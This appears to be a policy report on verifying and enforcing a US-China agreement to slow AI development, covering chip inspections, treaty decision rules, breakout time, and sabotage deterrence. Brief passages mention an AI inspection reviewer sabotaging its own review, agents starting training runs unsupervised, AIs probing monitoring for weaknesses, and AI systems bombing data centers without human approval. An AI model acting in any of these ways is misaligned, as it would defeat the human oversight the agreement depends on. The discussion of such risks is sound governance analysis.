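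On Friday the inspectors check the accounts of how the chips were used. At 40% utilization, the site's chips could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a week. If the inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, the remaining 5% could supply 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP a week, enough to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 in about eight weeks and the higher cap of 10^27 in about 160 years. The slow links make it hard to combine this time into one run, and the inspectors also speak privately with a few technicians of their choice. These checks would therefore give a good deal of assurance under the higher cap, but under MIRI's cap the inspectors would have to explain nearly all of the missing 5%.

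### Inspecting the whole laboratory

Checks on chips can't enforce a limit on automated AI research, which depends on how a laboratory organizes its work. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose whole-lab inspection to enforce such a limit.

American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say much of this material already exists, because AI companies log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. The inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible violations.

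To enforce a limit on automated AI research, the inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each one is for. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much computing power the company uses to run its own models, and whether an agent has started a training run by itself. For post-training, they would look at which skills the training data targets and measure how much the model improves. Safety training and narrow medical projects might stay legal while training in other skills stopped, and inspectors could not enforce that distinction by measuring power use.

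### Checking limits on research

A ban on certain research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, is even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, but leaves open which research to prohibit. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with declared organizations and five with the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

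Counting chips does little to check research into new training methods. Scher cites a study finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft leaves up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips.

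One of Scher's better ideas is to have inspectors or an automated system review the code before a large training run at a monitored site, looking for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A secret group might still invent a new method, but it could not easily use it in the largest data centers. The review would therefore limit the damage from research that the other checks missed.

Scher favors automated review of all code at declared laboratories. An AI system would read the code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the rest of it. Similar software could scan what people ask AI models to do and flag requests for prohibited research. AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses, but would struggle to prove to a foreign government that they scan everything. The reviewing AI would also have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage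 the inspection.

Some measures need almost no technology. Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research is going on. Scher says this would be cheap but would not stop a highly competent violator. Scher also includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening.

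Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Automating research makes such guesses even less certain, but closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

These objections are serious because governments could use the same tools to suppress legitimate research or spy on critics, as Scher warns. Rewarding whistleblowers and reviewing large training runs carry much less of this risk than putting monitoring software on researchers' computers. They also address two of the main dangers, secret projects and the use of new methods at scale, so a government could reasonably begin with them.

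### Better tools or more access

Choussat and Khoja respond to skeptics who think a slowdown has to wait for better technology. The skeptics argue that no country will accept checks that expose its secrets, and that the tools for protecting secrets can't yet withstand a hostile government. Making those tools secure could take years of research.

The skeptics appear to be right that most of the tools are still in development, though pilots are under way. The hardware engineering company Amodo is using a rack of H200 chips to build a system that re-runs work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report that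 makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that verifying compliance with rules for data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

An agreement may not have to wait for better technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code can tell training from inference without a special sensor. Choussat and Khoja are right that governments could send such inspectors now, and that the inspectors could check detailed rules on research that no existing device can check.

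Choussat and Khoja's claim that this would sacrifice little secrecy is weaker. They argue that rivals can already obtain most of what the inspectors would see, because employees change jobs, companies publish research, spies recruit insiders and hackers break into networks. All of this happens, but they don't estimate how much of a company's knowledge leaks. A spy gets part of it, often late, while an inspector with access to every message and line of code would see nearly all of it at once. As with shared capability tests, American companies would lose more than Chinese ones from equal access.

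Leaks could weaken the agreement itself. If inspectors passed a more efficient training method to their government, it could do more with any hidden chips, and both countries would be better prepared to race if the deal collapsed. Inspectors might also learn how to sabotage the other side's systems. Choussat and Khoja's argument would be stronger if it distinguished secrets a rival probably already has from those that would give it a new advantage.

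Military sites are a further obstacle. In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a commenter objected that inspectors would never see a classified site and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. Choussat and Khoja would look for unseen projects by comparing chip sales with declared chips. This comparison might reveal how many chips a military site has, but not what it does with them. The two governments would have to keep such sites small or accept a special form of inspection for them.

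How much secret information inspections could expose also depends on the kind of agreement. Because Plan A makes research public, inspectors would learn few new methods, and the main secrets left would be customers' data. Under a long halt, companies would keep their methods private, and a cheater would want those methods. Under a fixed ceiling, companies would still compete below the limit, so they would also have commercial reasons to resist inspections.

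Washington and Beijing could match inspectors' access to the limit being enforced. For a high training cap, they could begin with resident inspectors, power meters and limits on communication, without giving inspectors access to every laboratory's code. A limit on automated research would require something close to whole-lab inspection from the start, at least at the few companies at the frontier. Inspectors could read the most sensitive material on site and take home only their findings. As verification tools improved, automated checks could replace some of this access, beginning with access to code and model parameters.

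## Treaty bodies and decision rules

A US-China agreement would need people to receive declarations of chips, send inspectors to data centers and decide what to do when the inspectors find something they can't explain. It would also need people to approve large training runs, revise the thresholds, settle disputes and admit new members. The voting rules for these decisions could matter as much as the quality of the inspections, because evidence of a violation is of little use if the accused government can stop everyone from acting on it.

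### Who does what in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy and the budget and acts only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. Other countries can join the coalition and recommend changes, but they have no vote on the Council.

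| Job | Who does it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive lists of chips, at least every 90 days | Technical body | Nobody |
| Approve training runs above 10^22 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |
| Pause a training run | Technical body | Either Council member |
| Change a threshold | Technical body | Either Council member |
| Order a challenge inspection | Council | Either member |
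| Rule on a violation | Council | Either member |
| Amend the treaty or enlarge the Council | Council | Either member |

Scher and colleagues propose this design because the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and because a small Council can change the rules faster than a large one. Unanimity also protects the limits, since neither country can raise a threshold alone. But the two governments must also agree on the technical body's budget and Director-General, so either could obstruct its work without formally vetoing anything it does.

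The technical body's power to pause a training run looks especially weak. It can order a pause if monitoring reveals a worrying ability, but the government whose company is training the model can veto the order. It would be safer to keep every pause in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

### A request to lower a threshold

Suppose the technical body tests a model legally trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The Director-General thinks the danger is urgent and lowers the strict threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The change takes effect immediately but lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it. It is unclear from the wording whether a Council member could veto it sooner.

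An American company has planned a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the US government refuses to extend the change to the threshold. The old threshold returns on day 31, and the company could then finish its run in just over two days with 10,000 H100s (own calculation, assuming 40% utilization).

Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so China can still block a run by having its inspectors refuse. A government that loses a dispute over a threshold can therefore enforce the limit it prefers by refusing approval for each run that exceeds it.

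This makes the draft more cautious than its voting rules suggest, but it could also be abused. Chinese inspectors could reject a harmless American medical model to hold back a competitor, and the US government could complain only to the Council, where China has a veto. American inspectors could also retaliate. Inspectors should at least have to give a reason from an agreed list.

Deadlock also does harm when nobody is planning a particular run, because a fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. Over a six-month deadlock, the cap would become 1.7 times looser if methods improve threefold a year, and 4.5 times looser if they improve 20-fold (own arithmetic). The draft sensibly lets the technical body propose new thresholds at any time. Waiting for its review conferences, held only every three years, would be far too slow.

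### A demand for a challenge inspection

Suppose American analysts suspect that a warehouse in China contains 10,000 undeclared H100s. The United States asks for an explanation, which China must give within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees at once, China must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. By then six days have passed, enough for the chips to perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's cap (own arithmetic, assuming 40% utilization). The United States could save most of that time by requesting the inspection immediately.

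A faster request would not help if China used its veto. The draft requires consensus for every challenge inspection, so a Council member can block an inspection of its own territory, while an ordinary member of the coalition cannot. The two countries with the most computing power would therefore be the hardest to inspect. A refusal would look suspicious, and the United States could continue to use its own intelligence, but nobody would have inspected the warehouse. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator in disputes. It could arbitrate between two smaller countries, but it could hardly be neutral when one of its own two members is accused.

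Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If a country abuses the procedure, the Council can consider making it pay some of the inspection's cost.

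Copying this rule into MIRI's draft could leave nobody eligible to vote, because the accuser and the accused may be the Council's only members. The parties could enlarge the Council or make inspections automatic up to a fixed number. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. That limit could replace the veto as the main protection against harassment, and inspectors could still have to stay away from secrets unrelated to AI.

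The United States and China have already accepted such a rule for chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, no country had ever requested a challenge inspection by late 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

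Syria was an obvious case for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013, and by January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons it had declared. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and they documented further chemical attacks. In 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites instead of asking for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites the arms control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why Washington had not used the procedure if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

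A challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. A US-China agreement could reduce this risk by requiring each side to carry out several short-notice inspections every year, whether or not it suspects anything. A visit to a suspicious warehouse would then attract less attention.

### What routine inspections can do

Most successful inspections are routine. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of chemical plants in more than 80 countries by August 2025, or about 170 a year (own arithmetic). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

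New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, relied on each country inspecting the other's bases. The two sides made 18 inspections a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with problems. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, calls this commission "all-important" and notes that every US-Russian nuclear arms control treaty had one.

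The system broke down before New START ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START* recounts that both countries stopped inspections during the pandemic and that Russia then refused to restart them. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect its main limits. The United States saw no sign that Russia had broken out of those limits, but without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement and no talks under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

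A quarrel over trade or Taiwan could also halt inspections under an AI agreement. The gap would do damage sooner than under a missile treaty, because a country needs a long time to build many new missiles, while a training run on 10,000 chips can reach MIRI's cap in three days. The agreement should therefore set out what happens when visits stop for any reason, including a pandemic. Cameras and power meters could keep sending data, and large training runs could stop automatically until inspectors returned.

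A neutral inspectorate would not solve the problem of access either. In June 2026 Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of every site except the Bushehr power plant, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The agency could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### What chip inspections would cost

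In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) used three measures to roughly estimate the cost of inspecting AI chips. Baker concluded that the burden would be either lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (less than ten times as large).

The simplest measure is the number of visits. The IAEA made 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while the number of large data centers worldwide is estimated at 100 to 1,000. Even if there were 1,000, an inspectorate of the IAEA's size could have visited each about three times a year (own arithmetic).

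The number of chips to check also looks manageable. Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist today, and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. Baker estimates that the IAEA checks around 140,000 items a year, as well as 25,000 seals.

The last measure is lost production. Baker estimated that nuclear inspections cost 0.002% of the world's economic output by interrupting power plants, and that chip inspections would cost 0.006%. The chip estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it treats AI chips as the source of all economic output and assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. With 600,000 chips in the world, inspectors would examine about 138 a year, and 13,800 of the year's 219 million chip-days would be lost, or 0.006%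 (this report's reconstruction).

These estimates depend heavily on how many chips a violation requires. Under MIRI's cap, running 80 H100s for a year could be enough. If the world has about 40 million H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 9,200 a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation that used 10,000 of them, but 1.15 million for one that used 80 (own arithmetic, using Baker's formula). Baker's comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that a high cap is affordable than that a low one is. It also leaves out the cost of developing and installing secure verification hardware.

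Baker also concludes from the nuclear record that all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear facility in a country. But their early powers focused on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. An AI inspectorate could also start small, provided its founding rules let it expand quickly once somebody finds a gap.

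### Other ways to decide

The alternatives to a unanimous Council put the risk of error in different places.

| Rule | Lowering a threshold | Inspecting a suspicious site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous Council | Either government can block it after 30 days | The accused government can block it if it is on the Council | Delay helps whoever benefits from it |
| Automatic rules | Takes place on schedule | Goes ahead within a yearly quota | The schedule may not match technical progress |
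| Neutral technical panel | Panel decides from test results | Panel decides from the evidence | Governments may distrust its staff or ignore it |
| Mirrored national inspectorates | Both governments still have to agree | Each side chooses which sites to visit | Visits end when one side closes its doors |

A neutral panel would have a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute lets it apply nuclear safeguards to an arrangement between two countries if they ask. The United States and China could give an AI agency a similar role, though its staff would need enough expertise to judge frontier models and enough independence to contradict the governments that fund it.

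MIRI's draft combines a central technical body with mirrored inspectorates. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and each government reaches its own verdict. This is a good safeguard against a biased or incompetent agency, but it also gives each government a great deal of information about the other's industry.

The best compromise is probably to require unanimity only for loosening the rules. Scheduled cuts to the cap would take effect, pauses would stay in force and a fixed number of inspections would go ahead unless both governments agreed otherwise. Either country could impose some unnecessary burdens on the other but could not disable the agreement by refusing to vote.

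### Legal authority in the United States

An American president could conclude the agreement as a treaty or as an executive agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, which is difficult to win but shows support from both parties. An executive agreement avoids that vote, so the president could conclude it faster, but a successor could abandon it more easily. The Senate never approved the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018. Senate approval does not guarantee permanence, however, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

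An executive agreement might be enough for the United States and China to exchange chip counts and notify each other of large training runs. Mandatory inspections of private companies would almost certainly require Congress to pass a law, whatever form the agreement took.

The US rules for carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention show what a domestic law implementing an AI agreement might contain. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the government to get a search warrant if an owner refused to admit inspectors. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Congress later allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This created a veto that negotiators had kept out of the treaty, and the same could easily happen with an AI agreement.

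Some American companies already have government inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present (Scher et al.). But these inspectors work for the companies' own government, and it would be new for a Chinese official to have the power to reject an American company's training run.

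Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, even inside the United States, and may require a license. An American laboratory that let a Chinese inspector read its code under the agreement could therefore break the law unless the government issued a license or created an exemption.

### Scattered responsibilities in both capitals

Even with new laws, each government would have to decide which agency was in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Officials who know how to test frontier models have little power over them, and those with power lack the technical skills.

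In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, the National Security Agency has expertise in hacking, and the State Department has an arms control bureau. It is unclear which of these agencies would enforce an order from the technical body for an American company to pause a run.

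China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator registers AI services, its industry ministry sets technical standards, and its planning agency oversees much of the country's data center construction. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but can't give orders to these agencies, the security services or the army. China's nearest counterpart to the American testing center is a network of research institutes that doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do.

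Each country would need one national office authorized to collect declarations, escort inspectors and pass on binding orders. MIRI's draft requires each member to create or empower an agency to enforce its restrictions on research, and the same agency could take on these other jobs. Without a single office, the technical body could get conflicting answers from different ministries. The Asia Society expects something looser than a single arms control treaty to emerge over at least one or two years. It would combine political oversight, channels between technical experts and a few narrow confidence-building measures. That would leave time to set up the national offices, unless AI progress forces a decision sooner.

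### Countries that have to join early

Washington and Beijing can't count the world's new chips on their own, because inspectors also need the records of the chip, memory and equipment makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Japan, which supplies important chipmaking equipment and chemicals, would have to join early too.

Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing claims it as part of China and would oppose its joining as a state. For similar reasons, Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips. Neutral inspectors would be particularly useful in Taiwan, which would find it hard to accept Chinese government inspectors in its most valuable factories.

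In return, members could own and operate large groups of AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would deny them to non-members. Scher and colleagues also mention access to AI infrastructure and help with security as benefits. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates a similar incentive by banning members from trading the most sensitive chemicals with non-members, and only four countries remained outside it in 2025. The trade ban is unlikely to be the only reason so many countries joined, since most governments had little use for chemical weapons.

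For the chipmaking countries, this is a poor bargain. They already have access to chips, and MIRI's draft would restrict the research into better chips and manufacturing methods that their leading companies depend on for income. Only Council members would fund the technical body, but this would save the chipmaking countries little. They could reasonably ask for compensation for lost sales, guaranteed access to computing power and a say in the rules.

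Giving Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands full seats would make deadlock more likely. If every member had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, a Council of two would approve it 81% of the time, and a Council of six only 53% (own arithmetic). Beijing would also see the four as friends of Washington and demand seats for countries closer to China. It would be better to offer them a vote on tracking chips and equipment, but no veto over training thresholds or inspections elsewhere.

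## Responding to violations and preparing for collapse

No court can force the United States or China to obey an AI agreement. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and both have defied international rulings. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had used force illegally against Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 China refused to recognize a tribunal's ruling against its main claims in the South China Sea.

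Each government would therefore comply only while it expected to end up worse off by cheating or leaving than by staying. One reason to expect this is that the other side can respond in kind. After Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, for example, the United States began withholding its own. Responding in kind is awkward for an AI agreement, because it would mean answering one illegal training run with another. The injured side would do better to start by withholding something the violator wants, such as data, access or chips.

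### A ladder of responses

The table lists possible responses from the mildest to the most severe (own illustration, drawing partly on published proposals).

| | Mistake or dispute | Secret cheating | Open withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Request for an explanation, pause of the run in question | Private confrontation, short-notice inspection | Urgent talks, inspectors stay in place |
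| Next | Joint recount, excess FLOP deducted from later runs | Suspension of all the violator's large runs | Freeze on large runs in both countries |
| If that fails | Longer suspension, tariffs or trade controls | Cutoff of chips and equipment, sanctions | Cutoff of chips and equipment, sanctions |
| Last resort | None, unless evidence of cheating appears | Sabotage, in some proposals | Destruction of new data centers in Plan A, sabotage or force in others |

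Most violations would probably be small. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24. After a hardware fault, it restarts from a saved copy and repeats 15% of the work, which brings the total to 1.035 × 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic). The two governments could pause the run, agree on whether repeated work counts, and deduct the extra 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP from the limit on the developer's next run. A developer that reports its own mistake should face a smaller penalty than one that waits for inspectors to find it.

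A dispute over whether AI research is dangerous is harder to settle than one over how much computing power was used. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which might undo existing safety methods. The Chinese regulator thinks the work is safe, but the US government does not. Kokotajlo expects the United States to respond with ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs or extra controls, because a threat to destroy data centers over this would not be credible.

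A government that suspects secret cheating first has to be sure. Suppose 2% of the sites that analysts examine are illicit, and their method flags 90% of illicit sites but also 5% of innocent ones. A flagged site has only a 27% chance of being illicit. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 87% (own arithmetic). Evidence from one method may justify an inspection, but a government should have evidence from at least two before it does anything it can't reverse. It should also find out who is responsible. If Beijing discovers that a Chinese company has cheated, reports it and shuts the project down, Washington should treat the case much like a mistake.

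Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans as means of enforcement, and would let the coalition disrupt work on superintelligence if necessary. A chip cutoff works slowly because the country keeps every chip it already owns. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that gets no new chips for a year ends up with 38% of what it would otherwise have had (own arithmetic). China would also have less leverage than the US from withholding chips, since Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power this year as Nvidia. China would have to retaliate by restricting other goods, such as rare-earth metals, whose supply it dominates.

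Governments would need to prepare these steps in advance. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, say they do not expect a treaty but think a deadly AI accident could produce a hurried deal between Trump and Xi. They want Washington to have enforcement tools ready so that such a deal would hold.

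### Breakout time

An open withdrawal is easy to detect, so the main question is how long the other side has to respond. It has to act within the breakout time, before the departing party can build what the agreement prohibited. For a training run, that time depends on the number of chips the party can use at once. One million declared H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10^27 FLOP in

10^27 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

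or about 29 days. With 100,000 H100s it would take about 290 days. The next table gives the times for smaller runs as well (own arithmetic).

| Training run | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |

A run that exceeds the cap is not necessarily dangerous. A party could break MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP within an hour of leaving the agreement and have nothing better than a 2025 model. The important measure is how long it would take to train a dangerous model, and nobody knows how many FLOP that requires. The table also leaves out the weeks or months that developers spend on preparation, post-training and testing, though a government that planned its exit could do much of the preparation beforehand.

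If the party hid its intentions and began the run at a declared site, a response might take three weeks. In our own illustrative timeline, which uses the deadlines in MIRI's draft for the first week, a power meter raises an alarm on day 1, the accused government has until day 6 to explain, and inspectors arrive on day 7. They finish checking the records on day 14, and the other government decides what to do on day 21. If the run used 100,000 chips, about 270 days would remain for sanctions and negotiation, but with a million chips only eight days would remain, too few for any economic measure to work. With monthly audits, the larger cluster could finish almost the whole run between two visits. Kokotajlo cites such gaps as a reason to publish data center logs continuously.

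Breakout time also differs between the two countries. If the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, and each country could put a tenth of its share into one run, the United States would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10 days and China in 72 days (own arithmetic). China would have much less warning than the United States, so it has more reason to want protection against a sudden American exit.

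Negotiators can lengthen breakout time by keeping chips apart. To leave 90 days for action after a 21-day decision, they would have to prevent any party from quickly combining more than about 260,000 H100s (own arithmetic). Slow links between groups of chips would help, because the departing party would first have to rewire its data centers. Chips that stop working unless their license is renewed would help more if the other government had to approve the renewal.

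Better algorithms shorten breakout time further. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 29 days now would take about one day in three years on the same chips (own calculation). The parties should therefore recalculate breakout time every year, just as they revise the cap. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar target, limiting uranium and centrifuges to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

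### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Sabotage could range from quietly degrading a training run to missile strikes on data centers. The three argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

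Under a compute agreement, the same threat could be the last resort. Choussat and Khoja argue that if either country refused inspections or later revoked them, the other could still slow that country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, prefers sabotage and cyberattack if the United States falls behind China, because they might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He treats bombing as the final and most dangerous option.

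The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a rival may not notice the decisive advance in an AI project until after it has happened. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had human-level AI. The threat also needs a clear red line, and "destabilizing" is too vague to be one. A treaty would help by defining forbidden training runs in FLOP and providing inspectors to look for them.

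Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran repaired the damage and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer whose data center is destroyed may still have copies of the model elsewhere. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but one nuclear power would be attacking the territory of another.

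Making the threat of sabotage part of an agreement creates another problem, because each government has to tell its rival where every large data center is, and the rival could use that information to choose targets. The more seriously a government takes the threat, the more reason it has to hide chips, move them underground or defend them with troops. The threat may therefore discourage open withdrawal while making secret cheating more attractive. It is probably best for both governments to understand that sabotage is possible without writing it into the treaty as a routine penalty.

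### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is meant to make the threat less violent by arranging in advance how data centers would be destroyed. Under the plan, humanity "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction." Thezvi calls this a version of MAIM, but here both countries agree to make their new data centers vulnerable.

Under Plan A, new American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. Staff there would presumably destroy the chips first to keep them from the rival, which would remove the chips without missile strikes on either homeland. Each country would keep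 a reserve of computing power in "cold storage", with the two reserves sized to roughly restore the balance that existed before the deal.

The arrangement is there because the plan lets the world's stock of chips grow enormously while it holds back algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research nonprofit, works out what this growth would mean if the deal failed and the chips survived. Total computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, about five times faster. The speedup would be

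5 × 5 = 25 by 2033, and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 by 2040

A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a backlog of published but forbidden algorithms, which a defector could adopt almost at once. Many more companies and countries could start such a race.

Data centers would have to be destroyed very quickly to prevent this. Forethought doubts that inspectors could reliably detect a violation within days, especially if the violator had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. A defector could also copy its models to a safe place before it lost its data centers, disable the shutdown codes beforehand, or send troops to defend the sites. With a third major power, no single country could destroy every data center. If only China could reach some European data centers, the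 United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

The most serious doubt is whether either country would respond to a violation by destroying the other's data centers. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Here, the fear of retaliation would protect the violator, because if China destroyed American data centers in response to an American violation, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. Forethought notes that in Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. If only the cold storage survived, China would have 8% and the United States 80%.

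Besides destroying data centers, the other side would have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robot workforce to keep it from rebuilding. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia lobbied Washington out of some export controls, and expects far greater pressure against destroying an economy.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the economic loss might stop countries from destroying each other's computing power, Kokotajlo described a new president who strongly favors AI and some American companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. If the companies went ahead, Kokotajlo said, other countries might be "too chicken" to blow up the data centers. In Kokotajlo's view, the economic loss is deliberately large so that governments won't delete each other's chips over a trade quarrel, but only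 to stop something they fear even more. If they held back, they would presumably have judged the danger to be modest, and the world would at least have had several years of slower, more open research.

That defense relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and they will become more reluctant to destroy the chips as time passes. Suppose leaders think that losing their data centers would be a tenth as bad as a rival's project going catastrophically wrong. They should destroy the chips if they put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Once the economy depends on AI so much that the loss would be half as bad as the catastrophe, they should wait until the chance exceeds 50% (the numbers are this report's own illustration). Meanwhile, the growing stock of chips gives them less time to decide. The threat to destroy the chips would therefore become less credible as a breakdown became more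 dangerous.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would eliminate hesitation, but it would make false alarms much worse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that deliberately vulnerable data centers could invite a first strike, a seizure or destruction by mistake. An automatic system would also require governments to trust an AI with an act of war before researchers had finished the alignment work that the pause is meant to allow.

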